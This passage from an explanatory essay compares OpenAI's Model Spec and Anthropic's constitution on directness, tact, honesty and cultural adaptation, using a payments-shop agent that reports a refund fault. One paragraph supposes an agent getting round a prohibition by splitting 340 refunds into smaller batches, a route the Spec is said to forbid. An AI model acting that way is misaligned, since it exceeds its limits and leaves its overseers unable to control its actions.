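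The supervisors could also compare notes and, if one has read that the release must stop and the other that a second look would be welcome, argue about the facts without realising that they received different versions. The shop can avoid this by keeping one official record with the same fields for everyone and letting the agent adapt only the covering message. So there is a good case for adapting courtesy, language and the length of an explanation, but a much weaker one for adapting the wording that indicates how worried an overseer should be.

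### Developers' written rules on style

OpenAI has moved towards adaptation. Its February 2025 Model Spec had a section called "Be approachable", which OpenAI said described a warm default style and how it could be adapted, and another section on formatting. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced a later version of that Spec with one built around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version drops most of the detailed style guidance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's reason, which is that the form of an answer should follow each user's preferences. These depend on language, culture and the individual, and can be inferred from the user's feedback and context.

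Anthropic relies on a broad standard of honesty. The table compares the October 2026 Spec with Claude's constitution as it stood in June 2026.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Few detailed rules; form follows the user's preferences | Claude should give its real assessment and avoid vague answers meant to placate |
| Honesty | The model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is unsure of | No white lies, and no false impressions through emphasis or implication |
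| Tact | Care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected | Claude may choose a compassionate framing if it doesn't mislead |
| Cultural context | Culture is a reason to adapt form; relevant social norms apply | The honesty section makes no exceptions for culture |

The entries on honesty, care and social norms in OpenAI's column follow Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

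OpenAI limits adaptation. A user can ask for a particular point of view, but Infobae reports that the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision and should get both sides' arguments unless he has explicitly requested a partisan view. It also quotes a principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. That principle would rule out a gentler style for the refund module if it made the warning harder to notice.

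The new Spec also has a section on human oversight. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), models should make their actions legible, support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and report disagreements. They may help a user reconsider, but shouldn't treat a prediction of the user's eventual decision as the decision itself. Another rule forbids getting round a prohibition by indirect means. If an agent recognised "That may be a little difficult" as a prohibition, this rule would forbid it from splitting the 340 refunds into smaller batches.

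Anthropic is stricter about tact. It wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. In one of its examples, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have acted differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing would have helped, but it may point out that hindsight makes things clearer. An agent could write to its supervisor in a similar way: "Switching off the duplicate check caused the fault, which would have been hard to foresee."

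The constitution doesn't settle how indirect Claude may be, because vagueness depends on the reader. One office would read "The refund fault first appeared in the run without the duplicate check" as a plain accusation, and another would read it as a technical detail. Culture also affects what counts as a lie, though Anthropic's rule doesn't explicitly mention culture. Under that rule, a statement isn't a lie if both sides know that it isn't a direct expression of the speaker's view. A ritual offer like those in taarof would pass that test with an Iranian who knows the custom, but not with a visitor who takes the offer at face value.

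OpenAI and Anthropic both let a business restrict what its users can change. OpenAI's models follow users' instructions within limits the application's developer sets, and Anthropic lets operators, its term for such businesses, stop users from changing even the language Claude answers in. The payments shop could therefore make the report fields compulsory while leaving the tone to each supervisor. Mowshowitz notes that users of OpenAI's models can now explicitly override the rule on controlling and reporting side effects, so without compulsory fields, a supervisor who finds the warnings tiresome might switch them off.

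These are statements of intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude.

Outside the United States, the closest equivalent may be the Swiss AI Charter, part of the 2025 technical report on Apertus, an open model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The charter calls for clear and accurate answers, respectful communication and consensus-building, a value its developers associate with Swiss political life. These principles are too general to determine how bluntly a model should report a fault. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or other large Chinese developers have published detailed rules on directness and tact.
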